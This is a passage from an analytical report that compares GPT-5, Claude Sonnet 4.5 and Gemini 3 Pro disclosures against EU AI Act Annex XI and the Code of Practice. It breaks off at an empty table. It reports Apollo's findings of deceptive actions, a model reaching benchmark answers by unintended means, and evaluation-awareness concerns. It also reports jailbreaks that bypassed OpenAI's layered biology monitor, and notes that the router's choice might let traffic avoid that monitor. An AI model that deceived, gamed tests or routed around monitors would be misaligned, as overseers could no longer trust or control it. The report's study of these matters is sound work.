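Gemini 3 Pro is the only model in the 2025 sample for which a reader can combine a card and a summary. The combined ratings are these:

| Part of 2(c) | Card and summary | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Full | Nothing |
| Provenance | Partial | Names of datasets and websites |
| How Google obtained and selected the data | Partial | Reasons for choosing one source over another |
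| Amount | Partial | Any figure more precise than a band |
| Scope and main characteristics | Partial | Shares of each language, subject and source |
| Curation | Partial | Filtering criteria, and the share of data removed |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | Partial | Which sources Google rejected, and why |
| Methods to detect bias | None | Any method for checking the data |

The summary changes only the rating for amount, from none to partial. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have no summary and still have no public information on type, amount or bias detection. GPT-5 also has none on scope. All three models are rated partial on point 2(c) as a whole.

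Better answers to the template would help most with provenance. If Google listed the websites that supplied most of its crawled data, readers would know much more about where the data came from, but not why Google chose those sites or how heavily it relied on each one. Orr (2026) argues more broadly in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that laws about the composition of datasets leave hidden the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems. A complete list of sources would be useful to a copyright holder, but a competitor or a safety researcher would learn more from the proportions of each source and the reasons for them.

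The missing website names could expose a developer to copyright claims, while the missing proportions of the data mixture are valuable to competitors because finding good proportions takes many experiments. A developer might give either to the AI Office in confidence, but it would probably be more nervous about sharing the website names, since a regulator could act on evidence of infringement.

The lack of information about bias is harder to interpret. Annex XI covers methods to detect bias only "where applicable", so a developer that doesn't check its data might have little to report. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation here than for the amount of data or the names of websites, because a general description of bias checks would reveal few commercial secrets and might improve the company's reputation. The developers may instead concentrate on testing the finished model.

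## Evaluations, adversarial testing and system architecture

Developers publish much more about how they test their models than about how they make them. Test results fill most of the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cards, and Google DeepMind published a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. Section 2 of Annex XI covers this testing.

| Section 2 item | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
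| 1. Evaluation strategies and results | Partial (card) | Partial (card) | Partial (elsewhere) |
| 2. Adversarial testing and adaptations | Partial (card) | Partial (card) | Partial (elsewhere) |
| 3. System architecture | Partial (card) | Partial (card) | Not rated |

Disclosures rated "partial" differ widely. OpenAI describes its adversarial testing at length and omits mainly what would help an attacker, while Anthropic's card has no section on system architecture. The table leaves out Grok 4.1 and Llama 4, but neither would be rated "none" for evaluations, because xAI and Meta both report some test scores.

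### Scores and the strategy behind them

Point 1 covers a developer's evaluation strategy, which includes its test scores, its criteria for judging them, its metrics and its method for finding the model's limitations.

Anthropic states its criteria most explicitly. In its long virology tasks, a score below 50% rules out a dangerous capability and a score above 80% counts as evidence for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well above 80% on both tasks. Even so, Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and it applied them as a precaution. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide such questions on the evidence as a whole, but readers aren't told how much weight a test carries in that decision.

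OpenAI treats gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which it defines as being able to help a novice create severe biological harm. It says it has no definitive evidence that the model can do this. Every model OpenAI tested beat the median expert on a virology test, but none matched the median expert on open-ended questions about published laboratory protocols. The system card contains no rule for combining such results into a capability rating.

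Google changed the criteria in its safety framework between models to focus on expected harm in the real world. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an "alert threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, a warning level below the one that matters for deployment. Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach it, even though it did better on one set of biology questions and about as well on a virology test. The new criteria may be better, but readers can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the new model is safer than the old one.

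The choice of metric can matter as much as the criteria. A smaller GPT-5 reasoning model solved one simulated network attack in 2 of 30 attempts, or about 7%. OpenAI's main metric for these exercises is pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, which is 65% here by the usual formula. On a set of biology questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.48 on average and 0.79 when only the best of 30 answers counted. Anthropic prefers the average here because a malicious user couldn't tell which answer was right. A metric that allows repeated attempts makes more sense for a cyberattack, where success is obvious.

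Developers also try to bring out a model's best performance, since a model that refuses questions or lacks tools will score below its real ability. Anthropic and OpenAI both test "helpful-only" versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic also gives its models search and other tools, rewrites prompts after studying failures, and reports the highest score from any version. OpenAI lists similar methods but says it used them "where relevant", which doesn't show which ones it used in each test. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what the model can do.

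These differences make it hard to compare models even on a shared test. Several developers use a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. SecureBio itself measured 41.4% for gpt-5-thinking, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs. Anthropic reports 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with ten worked examples in the prompt. A gap that small doesn't show which model knows more virology. OpenAI describes the human baseline of 22.1% as the median expert score, while Anthropic describes it as the average.

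Anthropic is unusually frank about the limitations of individual tests. It says that one set of biology questions has no clear pass mark and no finished human baseline, and that comparing each model only with the last could hide gradual progress towards a dangerous level. OpenAI warns that its confidence intervals can be too narrow because they reflect variation between attempts at the same problems but not all the variation between problems. These warnings are useful to a regulator, but they mostly concern the limits of the tests. A reader learns less about how the developers looked for weaknesses that their tests don't cover.

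### Two tests a reader might try to repeat

Published scores are easier to trust if someone else can reproduce them. The annex doesn't require reproducibility, but the Code's safety chapter treats it as part of good evaluation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines it as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code, methods and conditions. One biology test from each of the two cards shows to what extent a reader could reproduce the scores.

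| | TroubleshootingBench (GPT-5) | Long-form virology tasks (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | Completing long virology tasks with several steps |
| Who wrote it | Scientists with PhDs in relevant fields | Anthropic with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science |
| Content | 52 protocols with three questions each | Two tasks, each covering workflow design and laboratory protocols |
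| Yardstick | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts | Below 50% and above 80% |
| Result | One percentage point above OpenAI's earlier o3 model | 0.89 and 0.88 |
| Missing | Protocols, questions, prompts and marking guide | Tasks, prompts and marking guide |

A reader with enough money could build a benchmark similar to TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI explains that the scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves, introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed result, and that other experts then reviewed the questions. But a reader who followed these steps would get a different set of questions, so they could check OpenAI's general finding but not its score.

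The description at least lets a reader judge how much the result means. With 156 questions, one percentage point is between one and two questions. Treating the questions as a random sample gives a score near the expert threshold a standard error of almost four points, so gpt-5-thinking's lead over o3 could easily be chance. The expert threshold is also rough, because it comes from only 12 people and depends heavily on the two or three best.

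The virology scores are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports a "max of 5" score for one task and a "pass@5" score for the other. If these terms have their usual meanings, "max of 5" is the best mark from five attempts and "pass@5" is the chance that at least one of five succeeds, so 0.89 and 0.88 measure different things. Both are probably higher than the model would achieve in a single attempt. The comparison with earlier models is also uneven. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower on one task because Anthropic hadn't used a helpful-only version of that model.

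There are good reasons to keep both tests private. Detailed virology tasks could help someone cause harm, and TroubleshootingBench works only as long as its protocols aren't online, where future models could learn them. Neither reason applies strongly to a regulator that keeps the material secure. According to Samwald and colleagues, a developer can show reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office enough of its evaluation data and code. It can also do so through peer review or successful replication by an independent group, so the AI Office won't necessarily receive the questions.

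### Adversarial testing

OpenAI reports that more than 400 external testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours trying to make gpt-5-thinking misbehave. Many of them looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The card gives enough detail to compare the main efforts:

| Testers | Time or scale | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 people with defence, intelligence or security backgrounds | Duration not stated | Anonymous side-by-side answers from gpt-5-thinking and o3 | Judged gpt-5-thinking safer 65% of the time |
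| Microsoft's AI Red Team | Several weeks, over 70 experts | Several versions of the model | Safety on par with o3 or better in most critical categories |
| Two groups testing for hidden instructions in outside content | Two weeks | ChatGPT and its connections to other services | 47 findings, 10 of them notable |
| 19 biologists with PhDs | 10 days, about 380 hours | API | 46 reports, 3 of them with practically useful content |
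| FAR.AI | One week, 80 hours | API | No full bypass with high-quality output |
| Testers on Gray Swan's platform | 28,367 attempts | Gray Swan's platform | 277 successes, or 0.98% |
| UK AI Security Institute | Duration not stated | Prototype safeguards and unpublished information about them | One bypass of every layer |

The results are not measured on the same scale. One reliable jailbreak shared online could matter more than thousands of failed attempts, so Gray Swan's 0.98% may be less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI says that its output monitor would have blocked the biologists' three useful reports. It also reviewed 60 of the Gray Swan examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

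The testers' access seems to have mattered a great deal. The UK institute had information about the design of OpenAI's monitor, its policy on biological content and the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI says this made it easier for the institute to find weaknesses than it would be for a malicious user. The institute found a jailbreak that got past all the safeguards, and OpenAI was patching that jailbreak when it published the card. FAR.AI found no comparable jailbreak, but it may have been less lucky or had less time. Its 80 hours of testing are therefore weak evidence that no such attack existed.

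METR, a research nonprofit, spent three weeks assessing whether gpt-5-thinking could act autonomously in dangerous ways. Apollo Research ran 26 evaluations designed to provoke deception and found deceptive actions in roughly 4% of cases, compared with 8% for o3. Both had some access to the model's internal reasoning. OpenAI also gave METR background information about training, which METR said made it much more confident in its conclusions. The card only summarises this information.

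The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model and its safeguards, but the passage on government testing includes only the British findings. OpenAI describes its whole account of the biological safeguards as a "public summary" of an internal Safeguards Report, which has further details that could help attackers. In this case, a regulator could ask for a document that evidently already exists.

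Anthropic did less adversarial testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for weapons risks, skipping expert red teaming and studies of whether the model helps real people. It relied on automated tests and a comparison with earlier models that already had ASL-3 safeguards. The UK institute and Apollo Research tested whether the model behaves as its developers intend (its alignment), and the card covers their findings in about two pages.

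Anthropic relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test for nuclear and radiological risks, and doesn't publish the results. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance. The AI Office could ask Anthropic for those, but Anthropic doesn't have the test details.

Google's testers are harder to identify, because Google DeepMind calls them only "third party evaluator(s)" in its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The evaluators rated Gemini 3 Pro's potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four levels, for radiological and nuclear risks. For chemical and biological risks, they found that the model might save time for trained users but had little value for others and was sometimes a hindrance. Google says the evaluators used a similar earlier version of the model, and that its own tests showed no material change in capability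 afterwards.

### Safety training

Point 2 also covers adaptations of the model, including fine-tuning. To address biological threats, OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking and its mini version to refuse any request for help with weapons, and never to give detailed, actionable help on topics that have both harmful and legitimate uses. On difficult prompts from biologists, gpt-5-thinking gave an acceptable answer 92.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for o3. OpenAI also trains its models to put its own system instructions above a developer's, and a developer's above a user's. It reports that GPT-5's faster model, gpt-5-main, got worse at this.

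Anthropic reports that its model responded harmlessly to 99.29% of single requests that clearly violated its policies, up from 98.22% for Claude Sonnet 4, and refused 0.02% of harmless ones. It acknowledges that these tests are becoming too easy to be informative. Both companies' cards give a fair idea of what safety training achieved, but a much less clear one of how it was done, since they omit the number of examples, the scoring rules and the balance between safety and other goals.

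### GPT-5's router and monitors

GPT-5 is a good test of point 3 because in ChatGPT it is a system of several models. A router chooses between gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking for each query, based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as how often users switch models, which answers they prefer and whether answers are correct. After users reach their limit, mini versions of the models handle further queries.

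This description explains what the router does, but not how often it picks each model or how often it picks wrongly. Both affect safety. In one set of jailbreak tests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.5%. The overall rate would be about 6% if the router sent 90% of such prompts to gpt-5-main, and about 1.1% if it sent 10%. A reader can't work out from the two models' scores alone which rate is closer to ChatGPT's.

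OpenAI also describes the protections against biological misuse around the thinking models:

1. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology.
2. If it does, a second model, the monitor, compares it with OpenAI's categories of dangerous biological information.
3. The system blocks content that the monitor considers unsafe.
4. Automated tools and human reviewers look for users who are trying to create a biological threat, and OpenAI can ban them.

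The checks apply to users' messages, calls to outside tools and the model's final output. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the monitor caught 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. Multiplying the two gives about 80%, but this isn't a reliable estimate for the whole system because the test sets were different. The results come from tests of an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, which uses the same protections.

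It is unclear how the router and the monitor connect. OpenAI says that the monitoring covers all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but doesn't describe equivalent protection for gpt-5-main. The router's choice might therefore determine whether the monitor checks a conversation about biology. OpenAI may protect gpt-5-main in another way, or may consider it too weak to need protection. It could also have left out the connection for security, since an attacker would benefit from knowing which route avoids the monitor. That would be a reason to share such details only with trusted outsiders, as OpenAI did when it showed the UK institute how the monitor works.

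Anthropic mentions parts of the system around Claude Sonnet 4.5 but doesn't describe the system as a whole. A smaller model summarises the model's reasoning when it gets very long, and safety classifiers operate in the finished product. Anthropic ran one of its refusal tests without those classifiers and warns that refusal rates in the product may differ, but a downstream developer would want to know by how much.

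### What the cards add to the annex

About a quarter of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card covers two subjects that Annex XI doesn't name. Roughly 26 of its 148 pages are about interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and another nine are about the model's own welfare. The card doesn't include the number of parameters, which Annex XI requires providers to document.

Interpretability arguably belongs under point 1. Anthropic is concerned that Claude may behave well because it recognises a test. Its researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this recognition and measured how the model's behaviour changed. This method can find a limitation of the other evaluations, although point 1 may not have been intended to cover anything so specific.

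The welfare assessment is a clearer addition. Anthropic looked at the model's preferences between tasks and at signs of positive or negative emotion, and had another Claude model score the conversations. In these conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed less emotion and sounded less positive than its recent predecessors, and Anthropic says it accidentally caused part of this change. *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5*, an independent commentary, notes that the Claude Opus 4 card also had a welfare section. The Code includes "non-human welfare" among its examples of risks to consider, but that phrase probably refers mainly to animals.

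These additions show that Anthropic is willing to write at length and publish unflattering findings. Research on interpretability and welfare can also attract staff and favourable attention, while competitors learn little from it about how to build a cheaper model.

### The Model Report

The Model Report gives the AI Office a fuller account of the tests, but the Code's safety and security chapter requires it, not Annex XI. Meta hasn't signed that chapter, so it hasn't committed to sending a report, though it may still have duties under the Act itself.

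Under Measures 7.1 to 7.5, Samwald and colleagues require much that is missing from the cards or appears there only in outline:

| Subject | Model Report | GPT-5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from tests | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Selected examples from a few evaluations |
| Size of the risk | Estimates, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards | A judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
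| Reasons for release | A detailed justification, the safety margin and conditions that would invalidate it | A general explanation of remaining risks |
| Security | The security goal, all measures and how they meet the goal | A short list of general methods, such as access control and monitoring |
| Plans | Techniques and assets for developing the model over the next six months, and expected changes | A few intentions, such as combining the models into one |
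| Outside testers | The access and resources they had, and their available reports | Summaries of many tests, often with the access they had |

Developers can choose published examples that make their model or test look good. The random samples address this problem, but five is still very few. If a marking guide gave the wrong score to 10% of answers, the chance of finding at least one such error would be 41% with five samples and 95% with 29. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and developers must also include any individual runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

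Plans for the next six months are probably among the most commercially sensitive contents of the report. Developers must also describe new architectures or training techniques if these materially change the risk landscape, for example by greatly improving a model's efficiency. The Model Report needs only a "high-level description" of the model's overall architecture, so the AI Office would have to request the more detailed description that signatories keep under Measure 10.1.

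Developers must normally submit this nearly unredacted report by the model's release, but they can submit it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. A developer that submits late must send an interim version with its reasons for release and any material changes in the risk landscape. Developers must update the report for their most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as the launch of a more capable model within a month.

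The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, providers must publish a summary only where systemic risks make it necessary. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the measures against the risks at a high level, but it may omit commercial secrets and anything whose disclosure would weaken the safeguards. Providers don't need to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed the process.

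Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their tests probably goes beyond what this measure requires. It does not require them to report 5,000 hours of red teaming or a welfare assessment, and a document of perhaps ten pages might satisfy it. A signatory could therefore publish much less than it does now without breaking this part of the Code or changing the copy it gives the AI Office.

Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro probably started as such a summary, though Google doesn't say that it based the report on its Model Report. The report follows the Code's sequence of identifying, modelling and assessing risks before deciding whether they are acceptable, and uses the Code's phrase "systemic risk assessment and mitigation".

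### Cards from 2026

Google's newer cards may contain less about these tests. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, its safety reports contain full results and its model cards contain summaries. But the Gemini 3 Pro report describes the results of its open-ended questions on weapons risks only in words, without scores. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google ran its safety tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) but published only a quick summary. He says the model reached only the same alert thresholds as Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have thought that such a small change didn't justify another long report.

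Anthropic still reports safety results that don't favour the new model. In the opening summary of the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model's alignment risk is very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. On a Transparency Hub page headed "Model Report", the company condenses its system cards into short tables. This page can't be the full document that goes to the AI Office, though its heading could suggest that to readers who know the Code.

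Developers also revise cards after release. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT's default model responds to people in distress, then compared the model's August 2025 version with an October update in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. In April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, OpenAI added a section to the original card on how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning.

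In March 2026, Anthropic corrected two web-browsing scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 after better cheating detection found more cases in which the model had reached answers by unintended means. One score fell from 74.72% to 74.01% and the other from 82.62% to 82.07%. Anthropic lists the old and new figures in a changelog. The Code requires a changelog for an updated Model Report, but Measure 10.2 doesn't require one in the public summary.

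## Independent scores of public documentation

Outside researchers have also scored what developers publish, and their scores are a useful check on the ratings above. The two main studies, both from December 2025, rate xAI very differently. It came joint last of 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study by researchers from Stanford and other American universities, but was among the leaders in the AI Transparency Atlas, the automated study by Mamirov and colleagues.

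### How the Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses the energy used in training. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. A company gets one point for each indicator it meets and nothing for a partial answer.

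The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources. Stanford CRFM hosts the results. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

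The average final score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. The paper gives two different scores for Anthropic (46 and 43) and for Meta (31 and 28), but only the higher ones are consistent with that average.

A company could use its report to publish previously undisclosed facts, so the scores partly reflect willingness to take part. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. Those six may also be less open in general. They averaged 3.5 points, against 4.6 for the companies that wrote reports, on six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the model's weights are public.

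### The fall since 2024

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the drop doesn't measure how much less companies now disclose. Only 9 of the 100 indicators are unchanged. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36, making several stricter. For example, a company could previously get a point for saying that its model generates text, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The set of companies changed too. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' announcement, mentions the new criteria, though its title doesn't reflect them.

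Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but not in its 2025 report, though its launch post for GPT-5 mentions Azure again. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but neither in 2025. Meta used to disclose how many chips it trained on (16,000), but for Llama 4 it gives only the total chip-hours. Companies have also become less willing to submit reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to do so, down from 74% the year before.

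### Results on the Annex XI items

Many of the indicators have no counterpart in Annex XI, but most of the annex's items have a reasonably close indicator:

| Annex XI item | Closest indicator | Companies that met it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1, 1(b) | Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Section 1, 1(c) | Five main distribution channels | 9 |
| Section 1, 1(d) and 1(e) | Basic properties, including size, architecture, inputs and outputs | 6 |
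| Section 1, 1(f) | Terms of use | 13 |
| Section 1, 2(b) | Stages of training and their objectives | About half |
| Section 1, 2(c) | Size of the data | 5 |
| Section 1, 2(d) | Compute used in the final training run | 2 |
| Section 1, 2(e) | Energy used in the final training run | 2 |
| Section 2, 1 | Evaluations of capabilities | 12 |
| Section 2, 1 | Evaluations of risks | 4 |
| Section 2, 2 | Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |

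Ten of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon emissions or water use of training. Meta disclosed only emissions. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed both compute and energy.

Writer met all nine indicators on compute while keeping its model's weights closed, which shows that a closed commercial developer can publish these figures. It may have less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI or Google, and its customers may ask for the information. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about training compute for the models estimated to have used the most.

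These are the results for the developers in the 2025 sample, as a share of the indicators in each group. Llama 4 is the only model in both the Index and the sample.

| Group of indicators | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | xAI (Grok 3) | Meta (Llama 4) | All 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model information | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| Data acquisition | 8% | 25% | 33% | 0% | 33% | 31% |
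| Data properties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 15% |
| Compute and energy | 0% | 0% | 11% | 11% | 22% | 26% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 32% |
| Mitigations | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 37% |

Some of these percentages overstate how much of the information required by Annex XI the companies disclosed. Google and xAI each got their one point on compute for disclosing that they own their training cluster. Meta's two points are presumably for that and for disclosing its carbon emissions. Anthropic's one point on model information must be for disclosing which other models Claude 4 derives from, because only seven companies scored in that group and all seven disclosed this. None of these facts is on the annex's list. Meta is the only one of the five companies that got credit for disclosing its model's basic properties, and none of them got any for disclosing the amount of compute,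 the training time or the energy used.

The zeros can understate what companies disclose. A company gets the point for basic properties only if it discloses all of them, so one that withholds only the number of parameters gets the same zero as one that discloses nothing.

OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote their own reports, and the researchers had asked for the figure and supplied a sample answer, so their gaps on compute are unlikely to be oversights. Google replied that figures for compute and parameters "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if it also had to describe the architecture and training data. It added that the combination could help attackers reverse-engineer its models. For environmental impact, it cited the lack of standard reporting methods. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google's concern about attackers, unlike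 its concern about competitors, might also apply to disclosure to a regulator if it doubted the regulator's security.

The scores on data may improve in the next edition. Wan and colleagues aligned the data indicators with the AI Office's template for training-content summaries, which are the documents Blankvoort and colleagues grade. OpenAI and Google published their summaries only in 2026.

### The AI Transparency Atlas

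The Atlas is much cheaper to produce. For each part of its framework, a program searches the web for public documentation and passes excerpts to three language models. Each model rates how detailed the information is, and the majority rating becomes the score. Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 AI models this way for less than $3 in total, whereas the Index took its team a year. They could therefore repeat the scoring whenever a developer releases a model or revises a card.

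The paper describes its framework as having 23 subsections, but its table of weights lists 36. Its legal baseline is Annex IV, which covers high-risk systems. Safety evaluation and critical risk make up 45% of the score, while implementation and sustainability make up 5%, including 1% for energy. No subsection covers the amount of training compute. A developer could publish nothing about its architecture, training data, data processing, hardware or energy and still score 80%.

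xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta scored roughly that, while most other developers scored below 60%. The models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour (148 of a possible 200), followed by hallucinations (124) and child safety (116).

### Why xAI's scores differ so much

The weights don't seem to be the explanation. A study that gives safety more weight will favour a company that publishes mainly safety tests, but xAI got no points for risks or mitigations in the Index, so giving these subjects more weight wouldn't help it. The table below applies the Atlas's weights to the Index's results. The categories match only roughly, and every company gets full marks for inputs and outputs.

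| Atlas section | Weight | Index group used | xAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation and critical risk | 45 | Risks | 0 | 27 | 9 |
| Model details | 15 | Release | 7.5 | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| Model data | 15 | Data acquisition | 0 | 3.8 | 5 |
| Intended use | 10 | Acceptable use policy | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | Full marks | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | Compute | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 |
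| Risk mitigations | 4 | Mitigations | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| **Total** | 100 | | **20** | **61** | **33** |
| Actual Index score | | | 14 | 46 | 31 |

The weights would explain nearly half of the gap for Anthropic, but very little of it for xAI or Meta.

For xAI, the choice of model probably matters more. The Index covers Grok 3, using information gathered in May and June 2025. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the November card for Grok 4.1, which focuses on safety tests. When Stanford HAI wrote in December that xAI shared no information about its models' risks, this was no longer true of the company's newest model. But even full marks for safety, risks and mitigations would raise xAI's total in the table only from 20 to 69. Any further points would have to come from subjects such as architecture and data, which the Grok 4.1 card barely covers.

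This suggests that the scorers' standards also differ. Meta is a better test than xAI because both studies looked at Llama 4, yet Meta scored 31 in one and about 80% in the other. The Atlas figure may include other Meta models, but they would have to be very well documented to explain so large a gap.

Language models may be too lenient as scorers. Wan and colleagues compared an AI agent's searches with their own for six companies. For the average company, the agent found useful information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on 8. It did worst on the resources behind a model, such as data and compute, where it found almost nothing new. It also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, and the researchers often needed expert knowledge to recognise them. If the three models in the Atlas tend to make the same mistake, a majority vote won't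 correct it. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers. They also credit the Grok 4.1 card with transparency about data and training, although the card's account of training is very short.

The Index is therefore the better guide to how a developer made its model, though its score for xAI is out of date on safety.

Neither study tests whether disclosures are true, so a company that published an invented energy figure could get the same credit as one that measured its consumption. The scores also don't show what documentation regulators have. IBM and xAI are 81 points apart in the Index, but they could have given the AI Office documentation of the same quality.

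### A score based on the Form

Research that scores documentation against the Act is still rare. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reviewed earlier work on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found only a few studies that refer to the Act, each limited to specific provisions and one type of document.

The closest to a score against Annex XI comes from the Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, took 20 questions from the parts of the *Model Documentation Form* that go to the AI Office. They added one about whether the developer had signed the Code. Two people answered the questions for 39 models from developers' websites, model cards and papers, giving up to two points for each. These are the average scores by subject:

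| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Architecture and properties | 97.0% |
| Model identification | 93.6% |
| Distribution and access | 81.2% |
| Use and deployment | 54.3% |
| Training and data | 48.4% |
| Compute and energy | 11.5% |

The architecture score is weak evidence about the closed models in the 2025 sample. Most of the 39 models are older or have open weights, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini are the only proprietary ones with a secret parameter count. The low score for compute and energy is more informative, because someone who downloads a model can count its parameters but can't tell how much electricity its developer used to train it. Developers gave no information about energy for 33 of the 39 models, even though they had released the weights of most of them.

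The worst-documented item was the types of AI system a model suits, which developers did not describe for 38 of the 39 models. They can hardly regard this as a trade secret. Dalerci and colleagues suggest that developers prefer to market their models as tools for any purpose. A low score can therefore reflect marketing or neglect as well as unwillingness to disclose.

### Whether signatories of the Code publish more

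In the Index, companies that had signed at least part of the Code of Practice scored an average of 11.2 points higher than the rest, mainly because they published more about the use of their models. Without IBM, the signatories' lead would be only about 4 points. The Code came out midway through the study, and Wan and colleagues believe that it hadn't yet affected the scores. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the Code.

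Signatories also scored slightly higher in the German study, averaging 27.6 points out of 42 against 26.3 for non-signatories. But they got two of those points for having signed. Without that question, they would average 25.6, less than non-signatories. They scored lower on training and data (45% against 51%) and on compute and energy (6% against 17%), probably because more of the non-signatories' models have open weights.

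## What developers' conduct shows about their willingness to tell regulators

The scores measure what developers publish, but a developer that publishes little may still be open with regulators. Four kinds of evidence bear on this, and they are easy to confuse. A developer may be legally required to give the AI Office a fact, such as the energy used in training. It may have pledged to do so by signing the Code of Practice. The AI Office may have asked for the fact. The developer may have provided it.

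Outsiders can usually check only the duty and the pledge, because the AI Office's requests and the companies' answers are confidential. Neither proves that the AI Office has the information. OpenAI and Google published their overdue training-content summaries only in July 2026, just before the Commission could impose fines. If they were that late with a document whose absence anyone could notice, their confidential files might have had gaps too. But they had more reason to delay the summaries, because copyright holders can use a public document against them.

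### What the five developers said about the Code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it.

All five companies announced their decisions in July 2025. The day after the Code came out, OpenAI said it would sign. Anthropic followed ten days later and praised the Code for advancing transparency, safety and accountability. At the end of the month, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that Google would sign but feared that some requirements, including any that exposed trade secrets, could hold back AI development in Europe. xAI called the parts it wouldn't sign harmful to innovation and singled out the copyright rules as overreach. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went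 far beyond the Act.

Google's statement is the most useful of these because it shows that the company signed despite worrying about trade secrets. Google apparently decided that the Code's confidentiality rules were good enough, or that the advantages of signing outweighed the risk. The European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies get if they prove compliance in other ways.

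The two refusals are harder to interpret. xAI complained mainly about copyright, but it could have signed the transparency chapter separately, so it presumably disliked something in that chapter too. It didn't say whether it objected to disclosing a particular figure, such as the number of parameters, or to the work of filling in the *Model Documentation Form*. Meta objected to the Code's legal scope. A company could have either objection and still answer a request that the Act clearly allows.

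### How the Form changed before they signed

The drafters revised the Form between March and July 2025. These are the main differences between the third draft by the European Commission and the final version by Oliver and Bommasani:

| Subject | Third draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
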